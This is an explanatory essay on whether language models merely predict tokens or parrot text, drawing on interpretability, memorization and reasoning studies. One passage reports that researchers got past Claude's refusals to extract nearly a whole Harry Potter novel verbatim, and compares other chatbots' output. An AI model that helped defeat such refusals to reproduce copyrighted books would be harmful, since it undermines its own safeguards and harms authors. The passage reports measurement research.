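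"Stochastic parrot" doesn't have a slur's history, so Bender has more say over it than anyone has over a slur. Still, she and her coauthors built it from a word that, according to Zimmer's column, has been used for people who repeat words without understanding since soon after it entered English in the 16th century. A listener who hears contempt in the phrase is therefore relying on an ordinary meaning of "parrot". Bender partly accepts this. In an interview, she says she now thinks the metaphor is better based on the verb "to parrot" than on the bird, because real parrots surely have some kind of inner life. But people use that verb to belittle one another. She also defends ridicule as a method in the interview, so she doesn't claim that her language is always neutral.

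Rahimi and Recht had the same difficulty with "alchemy". They explain in an addendum that they meant the word "not as a pejorative" but as a name for a method that produces practical results. On stage, however, Rahimi had wished for a society built on rigorous knowledge "and not on alchemy", which is hard to hear as neutral. Their phrase "rigor police" also backfired. They meant an inner voice that holds one's own arguments to a high standard, and they had to explain that they were not asking for vigilantes.

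The most telling case is Rahimi's remark about batch normalisation, a technique that makes networks easier to train. He had meant to say that nobody understands it but that it works amazingly well in practice. In a moment of stage panic he forgot the second half, and the addendum concedes that the whole passage might come across as dismissive without it. The omission changed neither his opinion of the technique nor his claim that nobody understood it, but the audience had only the words he spoke.

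Bender's intention seems to settle what she was trying to assert with "stochastic parrot," and it bears on whether anyone should blame her. It doesn't settle what listeners will reasonably take the phrase to mean, especially when they hear it from people who never read the paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute over whether the evaluation in a thick term is part of its meaning or only of how people commonly use it. On the second view, "stochastic parrot" could be a plain description in Bender's lecture and a sneer on social media, and neither speaker would be misusing the phrase.

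People can also use a phrase in ways its author dislikes. Sam Altman tweeted that he was a stochastic parrot and so was everyone else. This resembles what philosophers call appropriation, in which the targets of a pejorative adopt it to weaken its force. Bender reads the tweet as belittling people to raise the standing of the machines. On either reading, Altman applied the phrase to people rather than models, which is the use Bender considers insulting.

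Her explanation of why people take offence is less well supported. Some of them may well identify with the machines, but she offers no evidence about how many. An engineer also has a simpler reason to object, because a dismissive name for a product reflects on the people who spent years making it. LeCun called "alchemy" insulting in 2017 because he thought it insulted "a whole community" of researchers.

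## Does "just predicting the next word" settle what a model can do?

"Autocomplete" is a fair description of how a chatbot writes, one token after another. Many people go on to conclude that a chatbot can't reason, plan or understand. In June 2025 Tyler Austin Harper wrote in *The Atlantic* that language models write "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses" about which word comes next, a passage that Kelsey Piper quotes in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026). The Bullshit Machines' *Autocomplete in Overdrive*, a lesson for students, calls language models "predictive text generators" and warns readers not to think them capable of logical reasoning. Written out in full, the argument is:

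1. Developers train a language model to predict the next token.
2. So predicting tokens is all that the model does.
3. Nothing that only predicts tokens can reason, plan or understand.
4. So a language model cannot reason, plan or understand.

Few people state all four lines of the argument. They usually use the word "just", as in "it's just predicting the next word", in place of the middle two. Refuting the argument would not show that language models reason, because its conclusion could still be true on other grounds.

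### Training after the first round

Developers train language models to predict the next token, then train them further. Piper compared Claude with the basic version of GPT-2, which was trained only to predict the next token. When she typed "who was the president in 1880 answer in iambic pentameter", GPT-2 continued with confused text about the letters of a Mrs. Taylor, while Claude named Rutherford B. Hayes in clumsy verse. Piper concludes that today's chatbots are not simply next-token predictors, and that almost all their intelligent behaviour comes from the later training.

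Her comparison can't support the second half of that claim, because the two models differ in size as well as training. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, as she admits. In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, a talk he gave while working at OpenAI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson observes that GPT-4 seemed smarter than GPT-3, and GPT-3 smarter than GPT-2, even before any reinforcement learning. Post-training may explain why a chatbot answers a question instead of continuing it, but less of why the answer is good.

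One of Piper's readers objected that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage, and that later training only shifts the probabilities. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) makes the same point about GPT 5.1, which OpenAI advertised for its reasoning. On this view, the reasoning is a feature built out of token completion, not an alternative to it.

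The reader is right about the mechanism, but the meaning of "predict" has changed. The probabilities no longer estimate what comes next in ordinary text, so the model "predicts" only in the sense that it produces its output one token at a time. We can't infer from this what the model can do, just as we can't infer what people can think from the fact that they type one letter at a time.

Another of Piper's arguments is less convincing. She points out that a chatbot can produce surprising, unlikely text on request, and asks how a machine that produces likely text could do that. But a reader would expect surprising text after a request for it, so a good predictor should supply it.

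The first line of the argument also fails to distinguish a model from the product around it. Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London wrote that a "bare-bones" language model doesn't really know anything, because all it does at a fundamental level is sequence prediction. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that he meant only the part that computes the probabilities. That part is entirely passive, and he thinks it misleading to speak of the beliefs of something that never does anything. Several readers had taken him to mean that ChatGPT is just a next-token predictor and so can't have beliefs. He rejects that reading and regrets his wording.

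To make a chatbot, developers put the next-word predictor inside software that samples tokens from its predictions and takes turns with the user. They can then add image input, tools such as web search, and finally a robot body with a camera. Shanahan finds the word "belief" a little more fitting at each step. He tests the word on an everyday case in which one person asks another whether a pot is full of water. A robot could look, find the pot empty and change its answer, which a simple chatbot can't do.

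Shanahan is writing about the proper use of words, and he still urges caution with human terms. But his distinction between the bare model and the system built around it also affects claims about ability. A chatbot that can run a calculator program can multiply long numbers reliably, even if the bare model gets the answers wrong.

### Why stop at "token predictor"?

Going from "trained to predict tokens" to "only predicts tokens" requires choosing one description of the model and rejecting all others. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) ask why anyone should choose that one. A stricter sceptic could say that a language model only multiplies and adds numbers, and so doesn't even predict words. Yet hardly anyone calls ChatGPT "just a number cruncher". The three philosophers think people are right not to, because training rewarded the model for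 getting words right and the number crunching served that end. "Token predictor" describes that purpose, which "number cruncher" leaves out.

Developers go on to train the model to answer questions, give advice and tell jokes, so by the same reasoning it is a question answerer as well as a token predictor. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber conclude that language models are more like Play-Doh than WD-40. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but after children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. The makers of WD-40 developed it to displace water from machine parts, and they seem not to have altered it for its common use as a lubricant, so the three philosophers say it is still "just a water displacer".

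This is a sensible account of what to call things, but a thing's name does little to settle what it can do. Even if WD-40 is officially just a water displacer, it still frees a squeaky hinge. A language model could likewise be "just" a token predictor by design and still be good at something else. The third line of the argument would then be false even if the second were true.

They also object that token prediction can't explain why models differ in what they can do. Suppose that one model can name the baseball pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but can't explain how to whisk an egg, while another gives excellent baking advice. Both predict tokens, so to explain the difference one has to describe what each model has learned about how words, sentences and topics go together. Biologists had a similar dispute over the "gene's-eye view", on which natural selection acts on genes alone.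 Genes build organisms, but a list of genes leaves out how they work together in a whole genome. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber think that "just predicting the next token" leaves out the organisation of the finished text in the same way.

Scott Alexander answered Piper's critics with a related argument in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He argues that what a learning process rewards is different from the method the learner ends up using. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. Alexander adds that, on a leading theory in neuroscience, the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input. A child learns addition partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but afterwards simply adds.

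The analogy with evolution is enough to show that we can't infer a model's method from its training task. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, a survey chapter, make the same objection to people who assume that a simple training goal must produce simple processing. "Stay alive" and "reproduce" are simple goals too, and they have led animals to defend territory and form social bonds. Alexander goes further when he writes that the methods inside an AI look like "good, normal thinking". The analogy can't establish that, because evolution also produced jellyfish, which have no brains, and training might likewise produce a method quite unlike thought. Showing which methods a model has learned requires experiments on its internal workings, such as those in which researchers found a model choosing a rhyme before writing the line.

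### The redescription fallacy

The argument depends mostly on its third line, that nothing that only predicts tokens can reason. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) call the usual mistake behind this line the "Redescription Fallacy". People commit it when they argue that a system can't have some ability simply because we can describe its operations in simpler, less mental terms.

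For example, a basic chess engine scores a position by adding up the values of its own pieces and subtracting the values of its opponent's. A pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Suppose the engine can capture a knight with its queen or a pawn with its bishop. Taking the knight gains 3 points, but the opponent's best reply takes the queen, for a total of 3 − 9 = −6. Taking the pawn gains 1 point, and the opponent can't win any material back. The engine compares −6 with 1 and takes the pawn.

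Every step a chess engine takes is addition, subtraction or comparison, so it is true that the engine "just does arithmetic". It doesn't follow that the engine can't play chess well, since it plays by doing arithmetic in a certain order. Millière and Buckner use the example of a piano, which is a set of hammers striking strings and still produces harmony. They also point out that a brain is a collection of firing neurons, so the same argument would prove that people can't think.

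Millière and Buckner allow some arguments from how a system works. Such an argument is valid if it comes with evidence that a system of that description can't have the ability. For example, a chess engine that considers only its own move and one reply will miss a sacrifice that pays off four moves later. We can infer this from how the program works and confirm it with a test game. Knowing that the engine looks one move ahead lets us rule out a lot about its chess, while knowing that it does arithmetic lets us rule out nothing. Saying that a language model predicts the next token is more like saying that the engine does arithmetic, because it specifies the form of the output but not how much computation goes into choosing each token.

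The neuroscientist David Marr proposed describing any system that processes information at three levels, and Keller and Eisenmann apply these levels to language models. Here are the three levels for a chess engine and for a chatbot doing a sum.

| Level | Chess engine | Chatbot doing a sum |
|---|---|---|
| The problem it solves | Finding a good move | Finding the next token, which should be the right answer |
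| The procedure it follows | Looking ahead and scoring positions | Mostly unknown |
| The hardware that carries this out | Circuits that process binary numbers | Circuits that process binary numbers |

"Number cruncher" describes the bottom row and "next-token predictor" the top one. Neither describes the middle row, where a model's reasoning would be if it reasons. Programmers wrote the procedure in that row for a chess engine, while training produced it for a language model.

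Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deflating Deflationism* that the "just" argument needs two things to work. Explaining a model's behavior as next-word prediction would have to rule out explaining it in mental terms, and it would also have to be the better explanation. They doubt that the first explanation usually rules out the second. People explain a man's trip to the fridge both by his hunger and by his nerve cells, and few think they have to choose. Predicting the next token can also include a reasoning task. After "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", the next word completes the conclusion of a proof. The training task allows a model to get it right either by remembering the example, which appears in many textbooks, or by applying the rule.

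The simpler explanation, that a model predicts tokens, is not clearly better either. It does without beliefs or reasoning, but it fits whatever the model does. A model tested on whether it can keep track of what a character in a story knows is predicting tokens whether it passes or fails. "It matches superficial patterns" is a much stronger claim, because it implies that the model will fail when someone rewords the test. *Deflating Deflationism* suggests that people often think a prediction follows from "it predicts tokens" when it follows from this stronger claim.

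A careful sceptic can compare what models compute with what reasoning requires. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) argues that the usual definitions of reasoning do not fit the computations of a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current chatbots. It describes language models as implicit Markov kernels, which are rules that give the probabilities of the next state from the current state alone. That description alone would not rule out reasoning, because a chess engine also picks its move from the current position. The argument therefore depends on how reasoning is defined. If it means applying explicit logical rules to symbols, a network may well not qualify, but it might still be able to solve the problems that people solve by reasoning.

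### "Justaism"

Aaronson thinks people constantly confuse two questions. One is the empirical question of whether AI will match people at every task or take over from them. The other is the philosophical question of whether it will ever "truly think" or only appear to. A person could answer yes to either one and no to the other. He calls this confusion "the religion of Justaism". Its followers say that GPT is "justa" next-token predictor, "justa" gigantic autocomplete or "justa" stochastic parrot, and conclude that AI taking over from humanity is "justa" science-fiction fantasy.

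A commenter on Aaronson's blog wrote that GPT doesn't interpret sentences or learn, but only seems to. Aaronson jokingly replied that this was great, and that GPT wouldn't change civilisation but only seem to change it. The joke works because some of a program's effects are the same whether or not there is a mind behind them. If a program finds a contract clause that would cost a company a million pounds, the company saves the money whether the program understood the contract or only seemed to.

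Aaronson also complains that sceptics keep raising the standard. He says they treated chess as the height of human intelligence until the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, and then turned to Go. After a program won at Go, they asked for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Aaronson had bet a friend $100 that AI would reach that standard by 2026, and Keller and Eisenmann report that it did so in 2025. Anyone who had inferred a limit on the machine's results from the word "just" was wrong, though this doesn't count against sceptics who denied only that the machine truly thinks.

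His separation is less clear for words like "plan" and "reason", which people use for both an inner process and a kind of success. A teacher who says a pupil can't reason may mean that the pupil gets the problems wrong. Harper's article shows how easily people confuse the two meanings. According to Piper, Harper denied that language models understand anything and later promoted the article as a rebuttal to the claim that AI will soon transform employment. But an employer hiring a bookkeeper cares whether the books balance, and a definition of understanding doesn't determine that.

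Piper calls the next-word account "highbrow misinformation", the philosopher Joseph Heath's term for statements about climate change that are rarely technically false but mislead well-informed readers. Harper's readers learn something true about how chatbots produce text but come away thinking that chatbots can't do much. As a counterexample, she describes asking Claude to install GPT-2 on her computer for the column, which it did in under five minutes. Meanwhile, Claude was also modifying a video game for her. When the game crashed, Claude found her screenshot of the error message, read it and fixed the fault.

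Piper's two charges aren't quite consistent. The title describes the phrase as technically true, while the column calls Harper's sentence false. In that sentence, the claim that a chatbot chooses words by probability is roughly right, but the claim that it does so "not by thinking" doesn't follow from it. Piper's examples show that a token predictor can finish long practical tasks. That refutes the claim that it can't, but doesn't settle whether it thinks.

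### What the training task does explain

None of this makes the training task irrelevant. The best evidence that it can limit a model comes from Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. They begin with a popular criticism, that small errors add up. If a model has a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

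This argument assumes that one wrong token ruins the answer and that the model can't go back. But a model may have learned the right plan yet make an error while carrying it out, and software that checks for errors and tries again could correct that. Bachmann and Nagarajan asked whether next-token training could stop a model from learning the plan at all.

Researchers gave models a simple maze in which several paths lead out from a centre without branching, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The model receives a shuffled list of the links between neighbouring points, together with the start and the goal, and must write out the route. The route is easy to find by working backwards from the goal. The researchers trained several models on 200,000 mazes until they solved all of them without mistakes, then tested them on new mazes of the same shape. The models did about as well as guessing,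 choosing the right path about a fifth of the time when there were five.

The models failed because of how they were trained. When a model learns to predict the fourth point on a route, the training program gives it the correct first three. The model can then look up which link leads on from the third point, without using the goal's location. The models learned this shortcut quickly, but it doesn't help with the first step, the only one that requires a choice. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. To check, they started the models on a random path, and in nearly every case the models followed it to the wrong end.

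This is the kind of evidence Millière and Buckner ask for, because it shows how a particular kind of training prevents a particular ability. But when the researchers trained the same kinds of model to write the route backwards from the goal, the models learned the task well, while still predicting one token at a time. So the experiment doesn't support the general claim that token predictors can't plan. A chatbot that writes out its working before it answers could, in principle, trace the path backwards there and then copy it out in the right order.

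Knowing the mechanism also helps explain some well-known mistakes. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon who is to operate on his son says, "that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. *Deflating Deflationism* reports that language models kept giving this answer to a version in which the mother had died. A model might well do that if the familiar version was very common in its training text. Models also had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". They may receive the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", so they have no direct access to its letters.

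Grzankowski, Keeling and their coauthors warn against concluding from such slips that a model can't reason. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although it was Noah who took them, and nobody concludes that people can't reason. The warning is fair, but the model's mistake on the changed riddle also counts against Piper's advice to predict what a chatbot will do by imagining a very clever, motivated person. Such a person would notice that the mother was dead. Someone who remembered how the model learned would at least have thought to test a changed riddle.

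Simple descriptions also guard against reading too much into a fluent answer. Morgan's Canon, a rule in animal psychology, requires researchers to rule out simpler explanations, such as a reflex, before crediting an animal with thought. Millière and Buckner propose a version for language models in which the simpler explanation is memorization. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now called Blockhead, whose programmers had stored a sensible reply to everything anyone might say to it. It would pass for a person in conversation, but most philosophers would deny that it was intelligent. A language model may be doing something similar when it answers an exam it saw in training. Millière and Buckner treat memorization as the default hypothesis, but they argue against it because language models can combine patterns into new text.

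Researchers need to be careful for the same reason. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an argument by Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest that AI systems can act as "decoys", leading psychologists to mistake success on one task for evidence of a human-like mind. The deflationary account is strongest when a chatbot talks about itself. If it writes that it is in pain, the many descriptions of pain in its training text are enough to explain the sentence. Even *Deflating Deflationism* accepts that this explanation plausibly competes with the idea that the chatbot feels something. That kind of explanation isn't available when a model writes a working computer program that nobody had written before.

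### Does good prediction require understanding?

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks led to today's models, grants in a television interview that chatbots are just trying to predict the next word (CBS News, *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks*, 2023). But he says that "to predict the next word you have to understand the sentences", so it is crazy to conclude that they are not intelligent. In a longer version of the argument, which the statistician Andrew Gelman quotes in *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"* (2023), Hinton says that training something to predict really well forces it to understand.

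A very small language model is enough to test the first version. Suppose a program counts which word follows which in the text "the cat sat on the mat and the cat ate the fish". After "the", it finds "cat" twice, "mat" once and "fish" once, so it always predicts "cat" after "the" and is right half the time. Picking at random from the text's eight different words would be right one time in eight. If the same program counted words across a library, it would do far better than chance on ordinary English. It predicts the next word without understanding anything about cats, mats or fish.

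Hinton could fairly reply that he was talking about predicting the next word "really accurately", and the counter would soon go wrong in a real conversation because it looks only at the previous word. A larger table with entries for longer sequences would not fix this. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible sequences of twenty words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to store, and most long sentences people write are new. A program that predicts such sentences well must have found regularities that apply beyond its training text.

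Some of those regularities concern meaning. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* describes an early experiment by Alec Radford, in which a model learned to predict the next character in product reviews. The reviews weren't labelled as favourable or unfavourable, but the model learned to track whether a review was happy or angry because this improved its predictions. Hinton made a similar point about grammar and vocabulary in a 2018 lecture, which Robert Wright recalls in a book excerpt published by Fortune (2026). Hinton said that it works better to start with a system that has no linguistic knowledge, and that it has a great deal by the end of training. More recently, R&D World reports, he has distinguished large models from "just autocomplete", arguing that they use features of all the words in the context.

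So training on prediction can produce knowledge that nobody put in. But the maze experiment is a counterexample to Hinton's claim that it amounts to "forcing" a model to understand. Learning the route would have improved those models' prediction of the first step, yet they learned a shortcut instead. Training reinforces whatever improves prediction on the training text, which can be an understanding of the subject or a shortcut.

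Predictive accuracy is also a poor measure of understanding. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite a 2022 study by Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, who found that language models were already better than people at guessing the next token of web pages. The models probably did better because they had a better memory for facts and phrases, not because they understood the web better than its human readers. Gelman, objecting to Hinton, writes that he himself spends much of his time in research meetings doing "glorified autocomplete" in the style of a well-trained chatbot. People can similarly make sensible comments on a talk while half listening.

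Whether Hinton is right also depends on what "understand" means. *Machine understanding* (2026), a review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, describes some accounts on which a machine understands if it performs well enough, and others on which it must have a suitable internal model of its subject matter. If understanding is defined by ability, Hinton's claim is close to true by definition, at least for text that calls for that ability. If understanding requires an internal model, good performance is evidence of it but doesn't prove it.

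Hinton's demonstration is an example of this. He told GPT-4 that the rooms in his house were white, blue or yellow, that yellow paint fades to white within a year, and that he wanted every room to be white in two years. GPT-4 advised him to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones alone, adding that painting the yellow rooms would waste resources. Hinton took this as proof that it understood. The answer is good evidence that GPT-4 could solve a small planning problem, which the argument that it was "just predicting the next word" would have ruled out. Somebody would have to vary the puzzle or examine GPT-4's internal workings to learn whether it used anything like a model of rooms and fading paint.

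## What "stochastic parrot" claims and what the evidence shows

GPT-4's advice to leave the yellow rooms alone is awkward for anyone who thinks language models only repeat what they have read. It is no trouble for someone who thinks they have nothing they want to tell us. Both people might call GPT-4 a stochastic parrot, so we have to separate the claims before testing them. Four are common:

1. The model copies its training text. A correct result that nobody had written down before would count against this.
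2. The model uses only surface statistics, that is, facts about which words tend to follow or accompany which. It would count against this if a model gave the right answer where those statistics favour a wrong one, or if researchers found it working with something more abstract than words.
3. The model's words lack grounding, a connection with the things they are about. A model that could pick the coconut out of a row of objects would count against this.
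4. The model has no communicative intent, so nobody behind the text is trying to tell the reader anything. To refute this, one would have to show that a model has purposes of its own in writing, and people don't agree on a test for that.

The 2021 paper gives some support to all four claims, though not equally. Its famous sentence describes a language model as stitching together sequences from its training data, which sounds like copying, although stitching old pieces together can produce something new. The phrase "probabilistic information about how they combine" is close to surface statistics, and "without any reference to meaning" denies grounding. A few lines earlier, Bender and colleagues deny that generated text has behind it any intent to communicate, any picture of the world or any idea of what the reader is thinking. The paper therefore denies grounding and intent explicitly, but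 the copying claim comes mostly from readers' interpretation of the word "parrot".

Salvaggio works through this passage sentence by sentence. He takes a stochastic parrot to be a system that produces fluent text without informed intention or accountability, and he admits that this may not match what the paper meant. He also points out that the passage describes what the text rests on, not everything the model contains. Researchers who find something like a map inside a model therefore contradict the paper only if they also show that the model uses the map when it writes.

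Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, rejects the copying claim in her 2026 post, writing that language models are not designed for verbatim playback. She describes a model as parroting small spans of text, choosing each by how probable it is as a continuation. She also says that chance plays a part both when the model draws words and when training adjusts its parameters. Together, the paper and her post make the claims about grounding and intent, and some version of the claim about statistics.

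### Memorized novels and new theorems

Language models can copy, and they copy some texts extremely well. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues measured this in models that anyone can download. They cut books into passages of 100 tokens, gave a model the first 50 tokens of each passage, and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. For Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, that probability was at least one half for 42 percent of the first Harry Potter novel. To reach one half over 50 tokens in a row, a model has to give each correct token an average probability of

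0.5^(1/50) ≈ 0.986

which leaves almost no room for a different word. The same model had memorized only 0.13 percent of *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous fantasy novel.

Commercial chatbots have safeguards against this, but Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues got past some of them in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026). After they bypassed its refusals, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8 percent of the same Harry Potter book nearly word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8 percent without a bypass, whereas GPT-4.1 produced 4 percent and then refused to continue. A model that can reproduce most of a novel has stored a good deal of its training text, whatever else it has learned.

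New theorems test whether a language model has learned to do more than repeat text, because the model could not have copied them and a computer can check their proofs. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, credits the mathematician David Hilbert with defining a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements, "A" and "if A, then B". Anyone can check such a list line by line without knowing who or what wrote it.

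In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about a problem called 3-SAT. The problem starts with a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables, each involving three variables, such as "a or b or not c". The task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies all of them. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices, or about 10³⁰ when n is 100. Computer scientists had long known methods faster than trying every choice, but the hypothesis held that any method needs at least 2^(cn) time for some fixed c greater than zero. The refutation shows that for every c greater than zero, however small, some algorithm takes less than 2^(cn) time once n is large.

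The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, and that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation. One of its internal models had found the core algorithm without human input on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI released its work.

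Copying is a poor explanation here because nobody had published such an algorithm. Computer scientists had also built many results on the assumption that the hypothesis was true, so a system that repeated the most common view in its training text would have supported it.

A month later, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), the mathematician Levent Alpöge got Anthropic models to prove a generalized version of the Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. Aaronson soon had to add a note to his post because people on social media had missed the sarcasm in the title and were scolding him for applying a demeaning term from 2021 to the systems behind the proof.

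The system that proved the theorem did more than copy, though the credit belongs to the whole system, including any search software around the model. A defender of the copying claim could answer that the models stitched together known lemmas while a checker threw out the bad attempts. That may be partly true, but human mathematicians also build new proofs from old lemmas. A checker can only reject invalid steps, and there are endless valid but useless ones, such as 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 2 = 3, so something else had to choose the steps that led to the theorem.

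De Toffoli and Duede make a different objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They want to define a proof as something that people can share and follow and that, above all, gives them insight. The AI proofs meet Hilbert's definition, but De Toffoli and Duede argue that they don't meet this one. This is a serious disagreement about what mathematicians should want, but it doesn't support the idea that the models copied. At most, it shows that a system can settle a question without helping anyone understand the answer.

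### An Othello board and a planned rhyme

A sceptic could accept all this and say that mathematical writing has very rich surface statistics. To test that, researchers have looked inside models for something other than word statistics.

The best-known early study used the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing discs and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-type model on 20 million randomly generated games. The model saw only lists of moves, such as "E3, D3", and nothing about a board or rules. Its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. To rule out memorization, the researchers trained another copy without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible first moves, then tested it on those games. Its top choice was illegal 0.02 percent of the time.

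Li and colleagues then trained a second small network, called a probe, to work out the state of each square from the first model's internal activity. The probe was wrong on 1.7 percent of squares, compared with 26 percent when it was used on a model with random parameters, so the information came from training. Their next experiment answers Salvaggio's point about what the text is based on. They altered the internal activity so that the probe's output showed one disc flipped, and the model began to predict moves that were legal on the altered board, which shows that it was using its record of the board to choose moves.

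Othello has 64 squares and fixed rules, so it is much simpler than the world people talk about. Salvaggio allows that a model's text might rest on a model of "its own world", a closed system, and an Othello board fits that description. A model can also predict well even when its implied map is wrong. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a model on directions for taxi rides in New York. It almost always gave a possible next turn, but the street map implied by its answers included roads that do not exist. When the researchers closed 1 percent of the streets, its accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to 67 percent.

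In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic studied the inner workings of a full-size chatbot, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a replacement for parts of the network out of "features", patterns of activity that people can often match to a concept, and traced which features activated which others. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which, together with features for capitals, activated "Austin". They also found a more direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", which a model could learn just because "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" often appear together. But when they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which a simple association between "Dallas" and "Austin" would not have produced.

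In another test, researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymed. Claude's line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the end of the first line, before Claude had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". So a model that produces one word at a time can choose a later word in advance and write a line that leads to it.

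The most revealing example may be how the model added 36 and 59. It used one route to estimate the size of the answer and another to work out the last digit, then combined the two. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as schoolbooks do. That explanation looks like parroting, but the model had worked out the answer in its own way. The researchers wrote that Anthropic's method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so these cases show what the model sometimes does, not how it usually works.

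### Invented languages

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested the "strong stochastic parrot hypothesis", which they define as the view that token co-occurrence and similar surface patterns can explain what a model does. They designed tasks where surface statistics favour a wrong answer, so a model that relies only on these patterns should get them wrong. They described invented languages in plain English to GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and Qwen, without giving examples of correct output, and asked the models to use them. They tested Qwen with its step-by-step "thinking" on and off, and ran every model version 50 times on each task.

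In one task, the researchers asked the models for stories using three versions of a prompt. In the first, they listed letter pairs that are rare in English and asked for a story in a new language built from those pairs. In the second, they included the same list but asked for an ordinary English story, and in the third they asked for an English story without giving a list. If models only repeat what is in a prompt, the first two versions should lead to similar text. The table gives the median share of rare pairs in the stories, after the researchers removed stray text.

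| Model | English story, no list | English story, with list | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen (thinking) | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

The list had a small effect even when the models had no reason to use it, but the instruction had a far larger effect on every model except Llama. The researchers had included Llama as a base model, one without post-training, and its stories in the "new language" did not reliably differ from its English stories written with the list.

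In a second task, models had to add an extra, irrelevant verb with the ending "-qw" next to every main verb. Verbs close together in a text usually have related meanings, so a model that follows surface statistics should choose related ones. When Zimmerman and colleagues told the models to make the extra verb unrelated to the main verb, the two verbs became less alike in every model. However, some models often omitted the ending.

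The hardest tasks were translations between two invented languages. In one pair, the first language marks the past with "-qw", the present with "-jx" and the future with "-kz", while the second uses "-jx" for the past, "-kz" for the present and "-qw" for the future. A model that copies the endings will get every tense wrong. The model had to combine about 15 such rules, and Qwen with thinking sometimes matched the answer key exactly. The researchers also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from the tasks and found only one, in unrelated contexts. They then tested something close to a real stochastic parrot, a program that predicts the next token by looking up which tokens followed similar sequences in those collections. It predicted a token from the correct answer for only one of 12 versions of the translation prompts.

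Every model beat random strings on this translation task, but that is weaker evidence because the prompt and the answer share many letters, so a model could beat them by partly copying the prompt. The researchers therefore made a second translation task whose answers use none of the characters in the prompt. On a scale of similarity to the right answer, where 1 is a perfect match, the median was 0.65 for Qwen with thinking, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama.

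These results refute the hypothesis as Zimmerman and colleagues define it, at least for the models that succeeded. This shows only that some abstraction exists, not that models understand as people do. Their definition leaves room for argument because they accept that there is no sharp line between surface patterns and abstract ones. A defender of the hypothesis could call each new success a slightly deeper surface pattern, but the hypothesis would then rule out very little.

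### When common wording wins

The steep drop on the second translation task is also evidence for the other side. Models did worse as the correct answers looked less like ordinary text, and Zimmerman and colleagues connect this to earlier work in which Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. GPT-4 was right 51 percent of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13 percent when it was an unlikely one. The rule was the same in both cases, so a system that simply applied it would have done equally well.

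Training models to reason at length did not remove the problem. In *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), Kai Yan and colleagues changed a phrase in elementary school problems so that the familiar solution no longer worked. Leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, lost as much as 60 percent of their performance. They often solved the familiar version of the problem instead of the altered one.

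So the claim that language models use "only surface statistics" is false, but surface statistics still strongly influence their answers. Someone checking a chatbot's work should therefore look most carefully where the right answer is unusual, such as where a contract departs from the standard clause.

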